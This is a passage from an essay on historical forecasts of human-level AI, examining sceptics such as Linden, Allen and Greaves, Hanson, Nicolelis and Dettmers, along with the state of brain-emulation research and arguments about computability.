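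Loeb compared this to space travel. Rockets improved enormously in the twentieth century, but astronomers also discovered that the universe contains billions of galaxies, so the edge of the known universe moved away faster than any rocket could approach it. The comparison is apt, but it can also support the opposite conclusion, because discovering other galaxies didn't put the Moon any further away. Similarly, a new finding about neurons makes the goal more distant only if the machine has to match everything biologists know about the brain. If the machine only has to do what people can do, the finding doesn't change how much it has to achieve.

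Loeb gave no date and thought nobody could, because scientists cannot know in advance what they will discover. He also conceded more than most sceptics. He expected dense networks of what he called "1950s style neurons" to be hugely disruptive and probably to make whole professions obsolete, even if engineers never improved on those neurons. His argument is therefore compatible with very capable AI arriving soon.

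### Linden and Horgan on uploading and implants

In *The Singularity is Far* (2011), David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, disputed two of Kurzweil's predictions. One was that by the late 2020s tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries and create virtual reality from inside. The other was that by the late 2030s people would be able to scan a brain and upload its contents to a computer. Neither prediction was about AI, though the essay's title makes it easy to mistake Linden for an AI sceptic.

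Linden argued that the robots were too big to move between brain cells. Kurzweil had described them as seven microns across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body, but the gaps are far smaller. Linden compared this to driving a Volkswagen Beetle through an endless multi-storey block of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables filling every gap. The robot would also need a power source and a way to escape the brain's immune cells.

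His argument against uploading was much like Allen and Greaves's. He said that data about the brain were growing exponentially, but understanding remained "stubbornly linear". He pointed to genetics, where the cost of sequencing had collapsed but nobody could look at the finished human genome and see what makes people human, or how an egg becomes a baby. Most of the breakthroughs had come from small laboratories working at their usual pace. He thought neuroscience was similar. Researchers valued the Allen Brain Atlas, a map of gene activity in the mouse brain that Paul Allen had paid for, but it had produced few sudden insights.

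Linden expected neuroscientists to solve the brain's mysteries eventually. He said only that uploading by the 2020s or even the 2030s seemed too optimistic, and he gave no date for human-level AI. Anyone who cites him in support of long AI timelines also has to assume that AI requires the same understanding of the brain as uploading.

He and Loeb also disagreed about the pace of neuroscience. Loeb wrote that fundamental discoveries about the nervous system were increasing exponentially, which is why he thought the goal would keep receding. They can both be right if most discoveries add little to understanding, as in the toy model above, but neither offered a way to measure how much discoveries add.

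The science writer John Horgan was also mainly concerned with uploading and implants. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, a Scientific American update of an article for IEEE Spectrum, he argued that both would be impossible until scientists deciphered the neural code, the rules that turn spikes and other events in the brain into perceptions, memories and intentions. He called this the hardest problem in science and gave no date for solving it.

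Researchers had proposed many candidates for the neural code. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons fire faster when a stimulus is stronger, which suggested that the firing rate carries the message. The exact timing of spikes might matter too. Horgan gives the example of two patterns, 010101 and 100011, in which 1 stands for a spike. Each has three spikes, so they mean the same thing if only the rate matters, but they can mean different things if timing matters. With six time slots, a rate code allows seven messages (zero to six spikes) and a timing code allows 2⁶, or 64. Other researchers looked for codes in the joint activity of many neurons. Koch told Horgan that there might be no universal code at all, because brains may invent new codes as they need them.

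Horgan also reports a thought experiment by the neurobiologist Steven Rose, in which a "cerebroscope" records everything in Rose's brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. Rose argued that scientists could not tell from the recording what he felt unless they also knew his entire life story, because his response depends on his past, including a day in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over.

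This is a strong objection to reading thoughts from a brain scan. It is weaker against uploading, because an accurate copy would include whatever traces that day left in Rose's brain, whether or not anyone could interpret them. It has almost no bearing on AI, because a program that recognises buses has to represent them somehow, but not necessarily the way Rose's brain does.

### The step that depends on AI research

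Shermer argued that human-level AI needs software, that writing the software requires understanding the brain, and that this understanding is centuries away. Allen and Greaves were more careful about the second step. In AI Impacts's reconstruction, they considered three ways to get the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Their conclusion follows only if all three are slow.

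Their claims about neurons and neuroscience are relevant to the first two. Those claims do not show that building AI from scratch would be slow, so the forecast depends on their claims about AI research.

They thought AI was brittle. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill to play any other game. A medical program with detailed knowledge of the human body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. They saw no exponential improvement in AI and expected the complexity brake to slow it too.

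The programs of 2011 were brittle, and it was reasonable to doubt that they would lead to human-level AI. But there is less reason to expect a complexity brake in AI than in neuroscience. A neuroscientist has to explain the brain as it evolved, with all its complications, while an engineer can choose a design simple enough to work with. Engineers can also build a system without understanding how it does its job. Older medical programs relied on knowledge that experts had written into them, but a trained network gets its weights from examples, and its developers often can't say how it arrives at an answer.

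The tightrope example was also a poor guide to how much time was left. In an online discussion of the article, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* (2011), one commenter suspected that human-level AI would probably not be far off once an AI could make that inference. If so, programs would keep failing such tests until quite late, and the failures would be little help in judging whether the remaining wait was ten years or a hundred. Language models can now make inferences of this kind.

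In 2015, AI Impacts thought the most controversial claims were about the speed of progress in neuroscience and AI. It found too little support in the article to judge the claims in either field, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. That was a fair description of the AI debate at the time.

Since then, developers have made most of their progress without a detailed understanding of the brain. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who believes his field can help improve AI, told Middlebrooks (2024) in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* that the transformers behind modern language models bear "very little resemblance" to anything he expects to find in the brain. He called them almost a counter-example to the successes of brain-inspired AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary by researchers who want to copy brains, likewise describes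 modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brain emulations.

AI took a rough sketch of the neuron from neuroscience. The artificial unit descends from a 1940s model of the neuron, so scientists had already had this knowledge for over 60 years when Allen and Greaves wrote. The details discovered later turned out to be mostly unnecessary for AI, as one would expect from Byrnes's and Kokotajlo's arguments.

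### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves within about a week, in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). He complained that they had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but cited only his 2001 essay. He defended his trend lines by comparing them to the gas laws. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the pressure and temperature of the whole gas are highly predictable. He argued that individual inventions are likewise unpredictable, but the price of computing follows a smooth curve.

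This is a reasonable defence of forecasts about computing, but Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about understanding the brain, for which Kurzweil had no comparable curve. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of similar molecules. If human-level AI had depended on a few major discoveries in neuroscience, there would have been too few events to average over.

Allen and Greaves had emphasised how much the brain's structures vary, and Kurzweil took them to mean that every neural circuit is unique. His best argument was that this is impossible, because the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome that specifies it. He estimated that tens of millions of bytes of design information produce about 100 trillion connections. If the figure is 50 million bytes, or 400 million bits, there is one bit for every 250,000 connections. The genome can't list the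 connections one by one, so it must encode rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly. Kurzweil thought the cortex contained about a billion similar pattern recognisers.

The genome limits the amount of design information, apart from what the rest of the cell and the environment supply, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand. Linden had made this point three months earlier, observing that knowing the complete human genome had not explained how an egg becomes a baby. Kurzweil's argument is more useful for building AI than for understanding brains, because it suggests that a fairly small initial design plus a lot of learning can be enough for intelligence. He acknowledged that experience adds a great deal of information to the brain, and replied that it can do the same for an AI.

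He also conceded that understanding matters, and wrote that he had never proposed simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without knowing what its parts do. He said researchers would have to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use what they found to design intelligent systems. His date of 2029 depended on this work going quickly, so he and Allen disagreed mainly about the speed of neuroscience. Yet in the same passage he wrote that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain performs similar functions. That was a better answer to Allen and Greaves than his trend lines, but he mentioned it only in passing.

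### Hanson's replies

The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, thought people might copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, as long as they had good models of its individual cells. He had defended this view in January 2011 against the writer Tim Lee, who argued that nobody would ever be able to copy a brain in software.

Lee, quoted in Hanson's *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011), argued that one computer can exactly imitate another because engineers designed both to follow a precise specification. The specification shows which details matter. A brain has no specification, Lee argued, so a modeller must guess what to leave out, and small errors in modelling each neuron will grow into large errors across the whole brain, as they do in weather forecasts.

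Hanson answered that evolution did design the brain in one relevant sense, by selecting it to process signals. Any device that processes signals reliably must protect them from everything else going on inside it. A neuron has a huge number of physical properties, such as the position of every molecule, but only a few can carry the signal, or the brain would malfunction whenever something disturbed the rest. The weather has not been selected for this kind of reliability, so small disturbances in it spread.

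As evidence, Hanson noted that about 200,000 people already had artificial ears, which restore useful hearing without simulating the tissue they replace. He also noted that people keep functioning after a knock on the head, or on moderate amounts of drugs that interfere directly with signalling between neurons. He thought a copy that worked about as well as a mildly drugged person would be good enough for most jobs.

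The argument makes it plausible that a model can leave out most of a neuron's physical detail, but doesn't show how much. Hanson admitted that nobody knew how many properties carry signals, and that a larger number would make emulation harder. He also accepted that modellers would need a decent account of every cell type, and that they had good ones for only some. Lee took this as a change of position, because it meant people had to understand quite a lot about the brain after all. He added that even complete knowledge of the parts might not help, and cited protein folding, which he said experts considered computationally intractable. AlphaFold, an AI program from DeepMind, has since learned from examples to predict the folded shapes of most proteins, without simulating how they fold.

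Hanson made similar points against Linden that July. He deferred to Linden on brain science and agreed that Kurzweil seemed too optimistic, but complained that nobody can work out a finish date from "linear" progress alone. Neuroscientists would need 160 more years if they were 20 percent of the way there and covered another 5 percent each decade, but only 20 if they were halfway and covered 25 percent a decade. Hanson asked Linden for his own numbers for the narrower task of modelling cells, since emulation would not require explaining consciousness or decision-making. Cannon (2011) made much the same distinction in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, using the example that people ride bicycles without knowing the physics.

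When Allen and Greaves published their article in October, Hanson argued that people might be able to copy brains before they understood them, though he accepted that engineers had worked out the principles of flight before they could copy a bird in detail.

Hanson was right that copying the brain and understanding it are different tasks, but he too expected AI to be based on the brain. According to *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), a blog post about an interview with him, he considered emulation the most plausible near-term route to AI. The blogger agreed, and doubted that AI would get far soon "without exploiting the one existing model at our disposal". Allen, Kurzweil and Hanson disagreed about how much people needed to know about the brain to build AI, and how soon they would know it, but they gave much less attention to AI that drew very little on the brain.

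### Worms, flies and mice in a computer

Their disagreement about neuroscience is easier to judge now, because researchers have tried to simulate several nervous systems. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field. It was the first review on that scale in almost 20 years, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Making an emulation requires recordings of brain activity, a map of the wiring and a digital model that combines them, according to the launch announcement, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute that an emulation must replicate the architecture that produced the behaviour, which would rule out a program that only behaves like an animal.

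Researchers have simulated parts of Koch's worm, but forty years after its wiring diagram appeared, they still have no complete working model of the animal, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 a Chinese team published BAAIWorm, which connects detailed models of the worm's neurons to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards a target, a small part of what it does. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how it changes when the worm learns.

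Simulation of the fruit fly has advanced faster. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, demonstrated a simulated fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Its brain model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, with wiring taken from a real fly, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model uses integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no dendrites. Its synapses never change, so the simulated fly cannot form memories.

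In September 2026, the Janelia research campus, Cambridge University and Google published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced. The map covers about 166,700 neurons in the brain and in the nerve cord that controls the body. Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) gives the same count. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the work took ten years, including 44 person-years of checking by hand. Within two days of publication, a graduate student had used the map and an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, to make a virtual fly move around in the game Minecraft.

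Such demonstrations are easy to overrate. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote that nobody had uploaded a fly. Mineault looked into several demonstrations that had spread online and found that most did not run the full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. In one, a fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its author had overtrained it on a single track, and it made little use of what it saw.

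*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, August 2026) shows why realistic behaviour is weak evidence that a model is an accurate copy of a brain. The researchers connected a worm's neural wiring to the simulated body of a fly. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's senses, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The simulated animal walked very much like a fly, even though the combination makes no biological sense, because the trained network had compensated for the mismatch between brain and body. The researchers meant this as a warning to people who model brains. It also shows, on a small scale, that training can produce a skill without anyone understanding the biology behind it.

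Simulations of the cortex have grown too. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a model of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which they ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, so the modellers filled in most of the connections from partial data and statistics, and the model is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

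| Nervous system | Neurons | Wiring map | Human neurons for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | nearly complete since 1986 | 285 million |
| Male fruit fly | 166,700 | 2026 | 516,000 |
| Mouse brain | 70 million | none | 1,230 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | none | 1 |

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for the Wellcome Trust that the images for a complete map of a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Checking the computer's tracing of the neurons by hand would cost a further $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Better tracing software could greatly reduce these costs, because most of the money would pay people to correct its mistakes.

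The sceptics were mostly right about neuroscience itself. Maps of the brain have improved much faster than explanations of how it works, as Linden predicted, and a wiring diagram has not been enough to recreate an animal, as Allen and Greaves said. Nobody has anything like Kurzweil's brain robots, and uploading a person by the late 2030s looks very unlikely without enormous help from AI. Models of the fly brain give Hanson some support, because they can reproduce some of what its circuits do with very simple neurons. But they leave out learning, which an emulation of a person would almost certainly need.

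The slow pace could reflect a shortage of researchers rather than a complexity brake. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Even a tractable problem could take decades with so few people. AI has attracted far more money and labour, and the expected order of events has changed as a result. Allen and Greaves expected the understanding of the brain to come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, asks whether anyone could emulate a human brain in time to make the arrival of superintelligence safer.

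## Claims that no computer can ever reproduce the brain

The Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis said in February 2013 that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it", according to the Center for Genetics and Society. He called the singularity "a bunch of hot air" and told a scientific meeting in Boston that people would never download their minds.

Nicolelis pioneered brain-machine interfaces, which let an animal or a person control a device through brain activity. In his laboratory at Duke University, monkeys learned to move robotic limbs this way. In 2014 a paralysed man used an exoskeleton from his project to take the opening kick of the football World Cup. His claim is much stronger than Allen's or Shermer's, because if he is right, neither faster computers nor another century of neuroscience would let a computer reproduce the brain.

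### What "computable" means

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules specify what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Given enough time, such a machine, now called a Turing machine, can carry out any program that an ordinary computer can run. A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer for every input.

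Some functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

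Nobody has shown that brains can solve the halting problem either. Anyone who could solve it could settle many mathematical conjectures by saying whether a program that searches for a counterexample would ever stop.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. In a 2015 interview with Kathleen Miles, Nicolelis said that people misuse this thesis when they apply it to nature. He is right that the thesis doesn't prove computers can simulate every physical process. But it also doesn't identify a process they can't simulate, so he needs a separate argument that the brain is one.

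His usual examples of uncomputable processes are the weather and the stock market. In remarks that 33rd Square (2013), in *Miguel Nicolelis Says The Singularity Is Hot Air*, repeated, he said that nobody can predict whether the market will rise or fall "because you can't compute it". This confuses being hard to predict with being uncomputable. Take a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

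new x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

A pocket calculator can do this. But a small difference in the starting number roughly doubles with each step, on average, so a difference of one part in ten billion grows to the size of the number itself after about 33 steps. The rule is computable, and long forecasts fail only because nobody can measure the starting number precisely enough. The weather is hard to predict for much the same reason.

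### Electromagnetic fields

Nicolelis made his case in *The Relativistic Brain*, a short 2015 book he wrote with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who reviewed the book, describe Cicurel as a founder of the Blue Brain project, which aimed to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering.

The book proposes that the brain computes in two ways at once. Spikes are roughly digital, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. But electrical activity also creates electromagnetic fields, which are analog, meaning they vary continuously. Nicolelis and Cicurel think that bundles of white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, act as biological coils. The combined field affects when neurons fire, and their firing changes the field. According to *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a blog post about the book, they attribute pain, dreams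 and consciousness to this analog process, which they consider non-computable.

The fields may well matter, since experiments show that electric fields can shift the timing of spikes in nearby neurons. If this effect is important to thinking, compute estimates based on synapses leave out part of the brain's computation, and a wiring diagram is even less adequate for copying a brain than it already seems. But it doesn't follow that the process is uncomputable, because electromagnetic fields obey well-known equations, which engineers solve on computers to design antennas and electric motors.

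An analog process could do something no Turing machine can if its behavior depended on infinitely many digits of its values. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this for an imaginary neural network whose weights have unlimited precision. Such a network can, in effect, look up uncomputable answers in the digits of its weights. This is probably the best mathematical support for Nicolelis's position, but real tissue is too noisy to work this way. Suppose a voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and random fluctuations blur it by 0.1 millivolts. The rest of the brain can then distinguish only about 1,000 levels. Ten binary digits are enough to record the level, and computers routinely use 32 or 64.

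Noise is a particular problem for very weak fields. Nicolelis's later book, *The True Creator of Everything*, presents his theory in a chapter whose title refers to "One Picotesla of Magnetic Power". The Earth's magnetic field is about 50 million times as strong. It disturbs the brain less than that comparison suggests because it is steady, but such a faint signal is unlikely to carry extra digits of precision.

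Valdemar Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, raised a historical objection to Nicolelis in *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (2023). He points out that engineers used to build analog computers, whose circuits settled on voltages that solved differential equations. These machines disappeared because digital computers could simulate them with far greater precision.

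Nicolelis accepts part of this. In an interview from about 2016 with the documentary project The Mind of the Universe, he said that digital processes "can approximate, but they cannot emulate" analog ones. So the disagreement is about whether an approximation is good enough, which depends on its purpose. A crude one is enough for some purposes. For example, Setzer infers that Nicolelis's early interfaces turned brain signals into movements with multiple linear regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs.

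An approximation is much less useful for predicting exactly what one person will do. Nicolelis told Miles that nobody could predict, second by second, what he would search for online the next day, which is very likely true. But if noise affects a brain's behaviour, the same brain would also behave differently if someone could rewind it and run it again. An emulation would therefore only have to do something the person might have done.

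### Tissue that changes as it computes

Nicolelis also argues that the brain has no separate hardware and software. A desktop computer can run a program without changing its circuits, so the same program will run on another machine. In a brain, experience alters the synapses, which changes how the brain processes the next experience. Nicolelis and Cicurel conclude that the brain's information is embedded in its matter and that nobody can extract it.

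If they are right, uploading a person could never be like copying a file. An emulation would have to represent the tissue itself, including how it changes, and researchers are still far from that, since the fly models have fixed synapses. But a program can treat the state of the tissue as data and update it at every step. *Turing is among us* explains that computers can even change their own instructions, because they store them in memory the same way as data. Training an artificial network likewise changes how it processes the next example.

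Nicolelis makes a related argument that the brain is the product of countless random evolutionary events that nobody could repeat. He told Miles that nobody can reverse engineer something that no one designed. This doesn't rule out copying a brain that already exists, though it would be a good objection to a plan to evolve a human brain again from scratch. Hearts also evolved through random events, and surgeons can replace one with a mechanical pump.

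### The number of interactions

The brain has tens of billions of neurons that affect one another in nonlinear ways, so the combined effect of two signals can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Nicolelis said in the 2016 interview that this makes it impossible to work up from single molecules to the behaviour of the whole system.

Even if each of 86 billion neurons influenced every other one through the field, a program wouldn't need to calculate each influence separately, which would mean about 7 × 10^21 calculations at every time step. Physicists who simulate electrically charged gases face the same problem. They add up the particles' contributions to the field at points on a grid, then use the totals to work out the force on each particle. The amount of work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of particles instead of its square. Herbert and Byrnes suggested a similar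 shortcut when they objected to Dettmers's formula.

Even if no shortcut worked, a simulation that needed enormous computing power would still be computable. A requirement of 10^30 FLOP/s would imply a late date for brain emulation, not that it is impossible, and the dispute would again be about how fast computing power grows.

### The appeal to Gödel

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He showed how to construct a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules proved G, G would be false, so rules that prove only truths can't prove G, which means G is true.

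Some people conclude that minds can do something machines can't, because we can see that G is true while a machine that follows the rules can't prove it. Nicolelis told Miles that Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition, and that a computer will never produce it. In their book, Nicolelis and Cicurel build this into a theory of two kinds of information. Shannon information, named after the engineer Claude Shannon, is the number of bits needed to pick out a message, whatever it means. The other kind, which they call Gödelian information, carries meaning, and they believe that only brains can process it.

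This part of the book would matter most for AI if it were correct, because it would identify an ability that people have and computers must lack. But people know that G is true only if they know that the rules are consistent, and they have no general way to check that for a complicated set of rules. A computer can also prove that if the rules are consistent, then G is true, and it can add G to its rules as a new assumption. Gödel's theorem is about systems that never contradict themselves, but mathematicians make mistakes, and a program can also make a guess, test it and sometimes be wrong.

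The distinction between two kinds of information doesn't help the argument much either. A reader of the 2016 blog post suggested that the networks behind Google's image search might already handle the second kind. If handling meaning requires conscious understanding, image search is no evidence of it. If it means using words and pictures appropriately, anyone can test whether a computer can do it, and the book's definition can't settle the result in advance.

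Nicolelis has also appealed to Turing, saying in 2023 that Turing knew his machine would sometimes get stuck and have to consult an oracle, and that the oracle was a human being. Setzer, who had studied Turing's life, did not recognise the remark. A paper Turing published in 1939 described oracles as imaginary sources of answers to uncomputable questions. He wrote that an oracle could not be a machine, but not that it was a human being.

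### Exact simulation, consciousness and performance

People who make these arguments often conflate three conclusions: that no computer can simulate a brain exactly, that no machine can be conscious, and that no machine can do everything people can do. In 2013, Nicolelis moved quickly between the first two, going from the unpredictability of the stock market to the claim that all the computer chips in the world "won't create a consciousness".

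*The Relativistic Brain* is mainly about simulation. The Nicolelis Lab describes it as refuting the idea that any Turing machine will ever simulate the human brain, and Pacífico and Dantas report that its authors do not mean to play down AI's contribution to human progress. If "simulate" means matching every detail, the conclusion is probably true. But a Turing machine cannot match every detail of a swinging pendulum either, because the pendulum's position varies continuously and every draught disturbs it slightly. An exact match matters for uploading only if a person's mind depends on details so fine that the brain's own noise obscures them.

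The claim about consciousness needs different support. If consciousness is an electromagnetic field, a program that simulates the field may not be conscious, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. That would be so even if the field were perfectly computable. And a machine that generated the right kind of field might be conscious after all. Johnjoe McFadden, whose theory of consciousness closely resembles the one in the book, draws this conclusion. McFadden, in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, presents such machines as a route to both AGI and conscious AI. The theory therefore gives no support to Nicolelis's claim that "no engineering" can reproduce the brain. (The theory that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules is a different argument for non-computability.)

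How well a computer performs is a separate question from whether it is conscious. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* whether or not it was aware of winning. The physicist Vedral observes in *The Physics of Consciousness* that even a complete physical account of another person's brain and behaviour would not prove that the person is conscious.

A forecast that human-level AI will never arrive depends on the claim that no computer can match the brain's performance. Nicolelis's argument that a brain can't be simulated supports that claim only under the strictest form of the matching assumption, in which a machine must reproduce the brain's own processes. Chess is a simple counterexample. Setzer explains that a grandmaster finds a promising move by intuition and then checks it, while a program calculates its way through possible moves and replies. Chess programs beat the grandmasters even though programmers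 never managed to extract the grandmasters' methods.

Nicolelis's reply, given in 2023, is that a chess computer is merely more efficient, because the game has fixed rules. He said the same computer couldn't survive a match night at the stadium of Palmeiras, a football club in São Paulo, or understand why a fight had started there. He is right that skill at chess is not general intelligence, but nothing in the theory of computability implies that understanding a fight takes an uncomputable function. He also said that algorithms are not intelligent "by definition", because intelligence is a property of organisms that natural selection has produced. No machine could count as intelligent under that definition, whatever it could do, so the definition can't support a forecast about what machines will do.

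In the 2016 interview he argued more directly that machines can't surpass people, because technology can never be more complex than the mind that created it. He gave no measure of complexity for checking this claim. Even if it is true, a machine can be less complex than its maker and still be better at a task, as chess programs are at chess.

### Critics and tests

Setzer's 2023 article is the most detailed direct answer to Nicolelis, though Setzer agrees that much in human beings is not computable. He also thinks that machines will never have feelings and doubts that the brain produces thought. He offered to add any reply from Nicolelis to the article, but the version of 24 July 2023 contains none.

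Other neuroscientists disagree with Nicolelis about emulation, though many shared his doubts about the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European effort to model the brain in a supercomputer. Miles also cites Winfried Denk, who invented a brain-mapping technique and thought in 2015 that a digital replica of a person's mind might be possible in about 40 years.

Nicolelis acknowledged in the 2016 interview that his view was not yet mainstream. He said the same had been true of his early work on recording from many neurons at once, and that new ideas have to prove their worth. He and Cicurel offered 23 predictions that could falsify their theory, according to Danaylov's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (2015). One prediction is that the white-matter coils stop working during deep sleep and anaesthesia.

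Such tests could show whether the fields matter for consciousness, which would be an important discovery. But they can't establish that the fields are uncomputable, because an experiment produces a finite number of measurements, each with limited precision, and some computable model will always fit them.

### What Nicolelis has said since ChatGPT

Nicolelis has not narrowed his claim in response to large language models. The full title of his chapter in *The human brain, the true creator of everything* (Nicolelis, 2018) ends with the words "cannot be simulated by any turing machine". In a July 2023 interview about ChatGPT with the newspaper Folha de São Paulo (Setzer reprints it in full), he said that AI is neither intelligent nor artificial, and that it is impossible to simulate the biological mechanisms the brain uses to make decisions.

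The interviewer asked about the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimate that human minds might be obsolete in the labour market by 2037. Nicolelis answered that intelligence, intuition, creativity and the sense of beauty are non-computable, and asked what the formula for beauty was. But people can't write down a formula for recognising a cat either, and neural networks learn to recognise cats from examples. He also said that AI could not replace human work completely, but that is a claim about performance and doesn't follow from his arguments about simulating the brain.

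His objections to machine-written text did change. In 2015 he told Miles that text composed by a computer would have no metaphors, second meanings or irony, all of which language models now produce. In 2023 he objected to where the text comes from, calling ChatGPT a great plagiarist that mixes the work of thousands of people, and didn't return to metaphor or irony. Setzer, who is no more sympathetic to the idea of thinking machines, called the quality of the text a marvel of technology and wrote that no computer scientist would have thought it possible ten years earlier.

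Since then Nicolelis has talked more about economics and society. Santos (2025), in *Nicolelis*, reported his view that the AI bubble was about to burst. In June 2026 he warned that AI threatened Brazil's sovereignty, education, jobs and democracy, according to Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026). His view of the brain has not changed. At an event in São Paulo in September, he said the brain is not a computer, "never was and never will be", as Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026) reported in Portuguese.

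Two weeks earlier, in Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), he had called the hope of reproducing the brain and mind in digital systems a great illusion that has lasted 80 years. He also said that AI makes no difference to ordinary people's lives and costs companies more than the workers it replaces. Yet he named journalism, graphic arts, illustration and audiovisual production as fields where human work is disappearing. If he is right about those jobs, employers are already replacing people with machines, though no one has simulated a brain.

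## Forecasts since 2020 that kept the argument

Nicolelis thinks no computer can reproduce the brain, however fast it is. In August 2020, Dettmers came close to the same conclusion, but his reason was that computers would never be fast enough. Posting as tim_dettmers in a thread on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI timelines, he wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers".

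In his 2015 post, he gave dates for when a computer would be as powerful as the brain. By 2020 he thought ordinary computers would never be that powerful, though he said his opinion had not changed.

### A ceiling on computing power

Dettmers began from the premise that intelligence is "all about compute capabilities" and listed the limits on computers. Nobody can build a structure smaller than an atom, or remove more than a certain amount of heat from each square centimetre of a chip. Smaller circuits have more manufacturing defects. Signals can't travel faster than light, and a chip's fast memory doesn't gain speed in proportion to its size.

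He expected chipmakers to reach all these limits within a few years, and thought roughly two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic. Using more chips would not help much, because they would spend too long communicating. He said doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time. Networks that use only some of their parts for each input might add another one or two orders of magnitude, which he considered far too little.

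These limits make AGI impossible only if it needs more computing power than they allow. In the thread, Dettmers gave no figure for how much it needs. In a follow-up comment, he wrote that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design, and runs on about 20 watts. He argued that silicon that dense would overheat, and that no factory could make it reliably. Growing a brain from scratch would require understanding it down to its proteins, which he thought scientists would probably never do. He concluded that nobody could replicate a human brain. A machine that got its computing power in some other way might be "superior in many aspects", but he would not call it AGI.

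This is a very strict form of the matching assumption. It also treats density as total computing power, although a computer can be much larger than a head. Another participant in the thread calculated that light travels 1,500 kilometres, nearly the radius of the Moon, in the roughly five milliseconds a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next. A computer the size of the Moon could therefore pass signals between its parts about as quickly as a brain does. The participant thought the real obstacles were the memory and switches of the day, which engineers could improve.

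Dettmers allowed one exception, quantum computing. He cited Neven's law, the observation that quantum computers seem to improve double exponentially (as in 4, 16, 256, 65,536) rather than exponentially (as in 2, 4, 8, 16). On that basis, he thought quantum computers could overtake classical ones in 2035 and be unimaginably more powerful by 2037.

But quantum computers make many errors, and correcting them takes extra hardware. If the hardware needed for correction also grows exponentially, Dettmers wrote, quantum computers will be interesting for chemistry but useless for AI, and he noted that the data so far suggested it would. Also, nobody knew what quantum AI programs would look like or how to feed data to a quantum computer fast enough. His forecast still had its only peak between 2035 and 2037, with no probability afterwards. A friend then advised him to put the remaining probability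 after 2100, which on the thread's form also covered "never".

### The same hardware limits, a different forecast

Dettmers defined AGI strictly, as a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and responds to any problem as sensibly as a competent person would. He conceded that his forecast would be much like that of Ethan Perez, another AI researcher in the thread, if the system could make stupid mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average.

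Perez thought existing methods might lead to AGI in three stages. Developers would build a language model with human-level language ability, then teach it to see, and then teach it to act, for example by using websites. He gave the stages chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, so the chance of completing all three was

3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4

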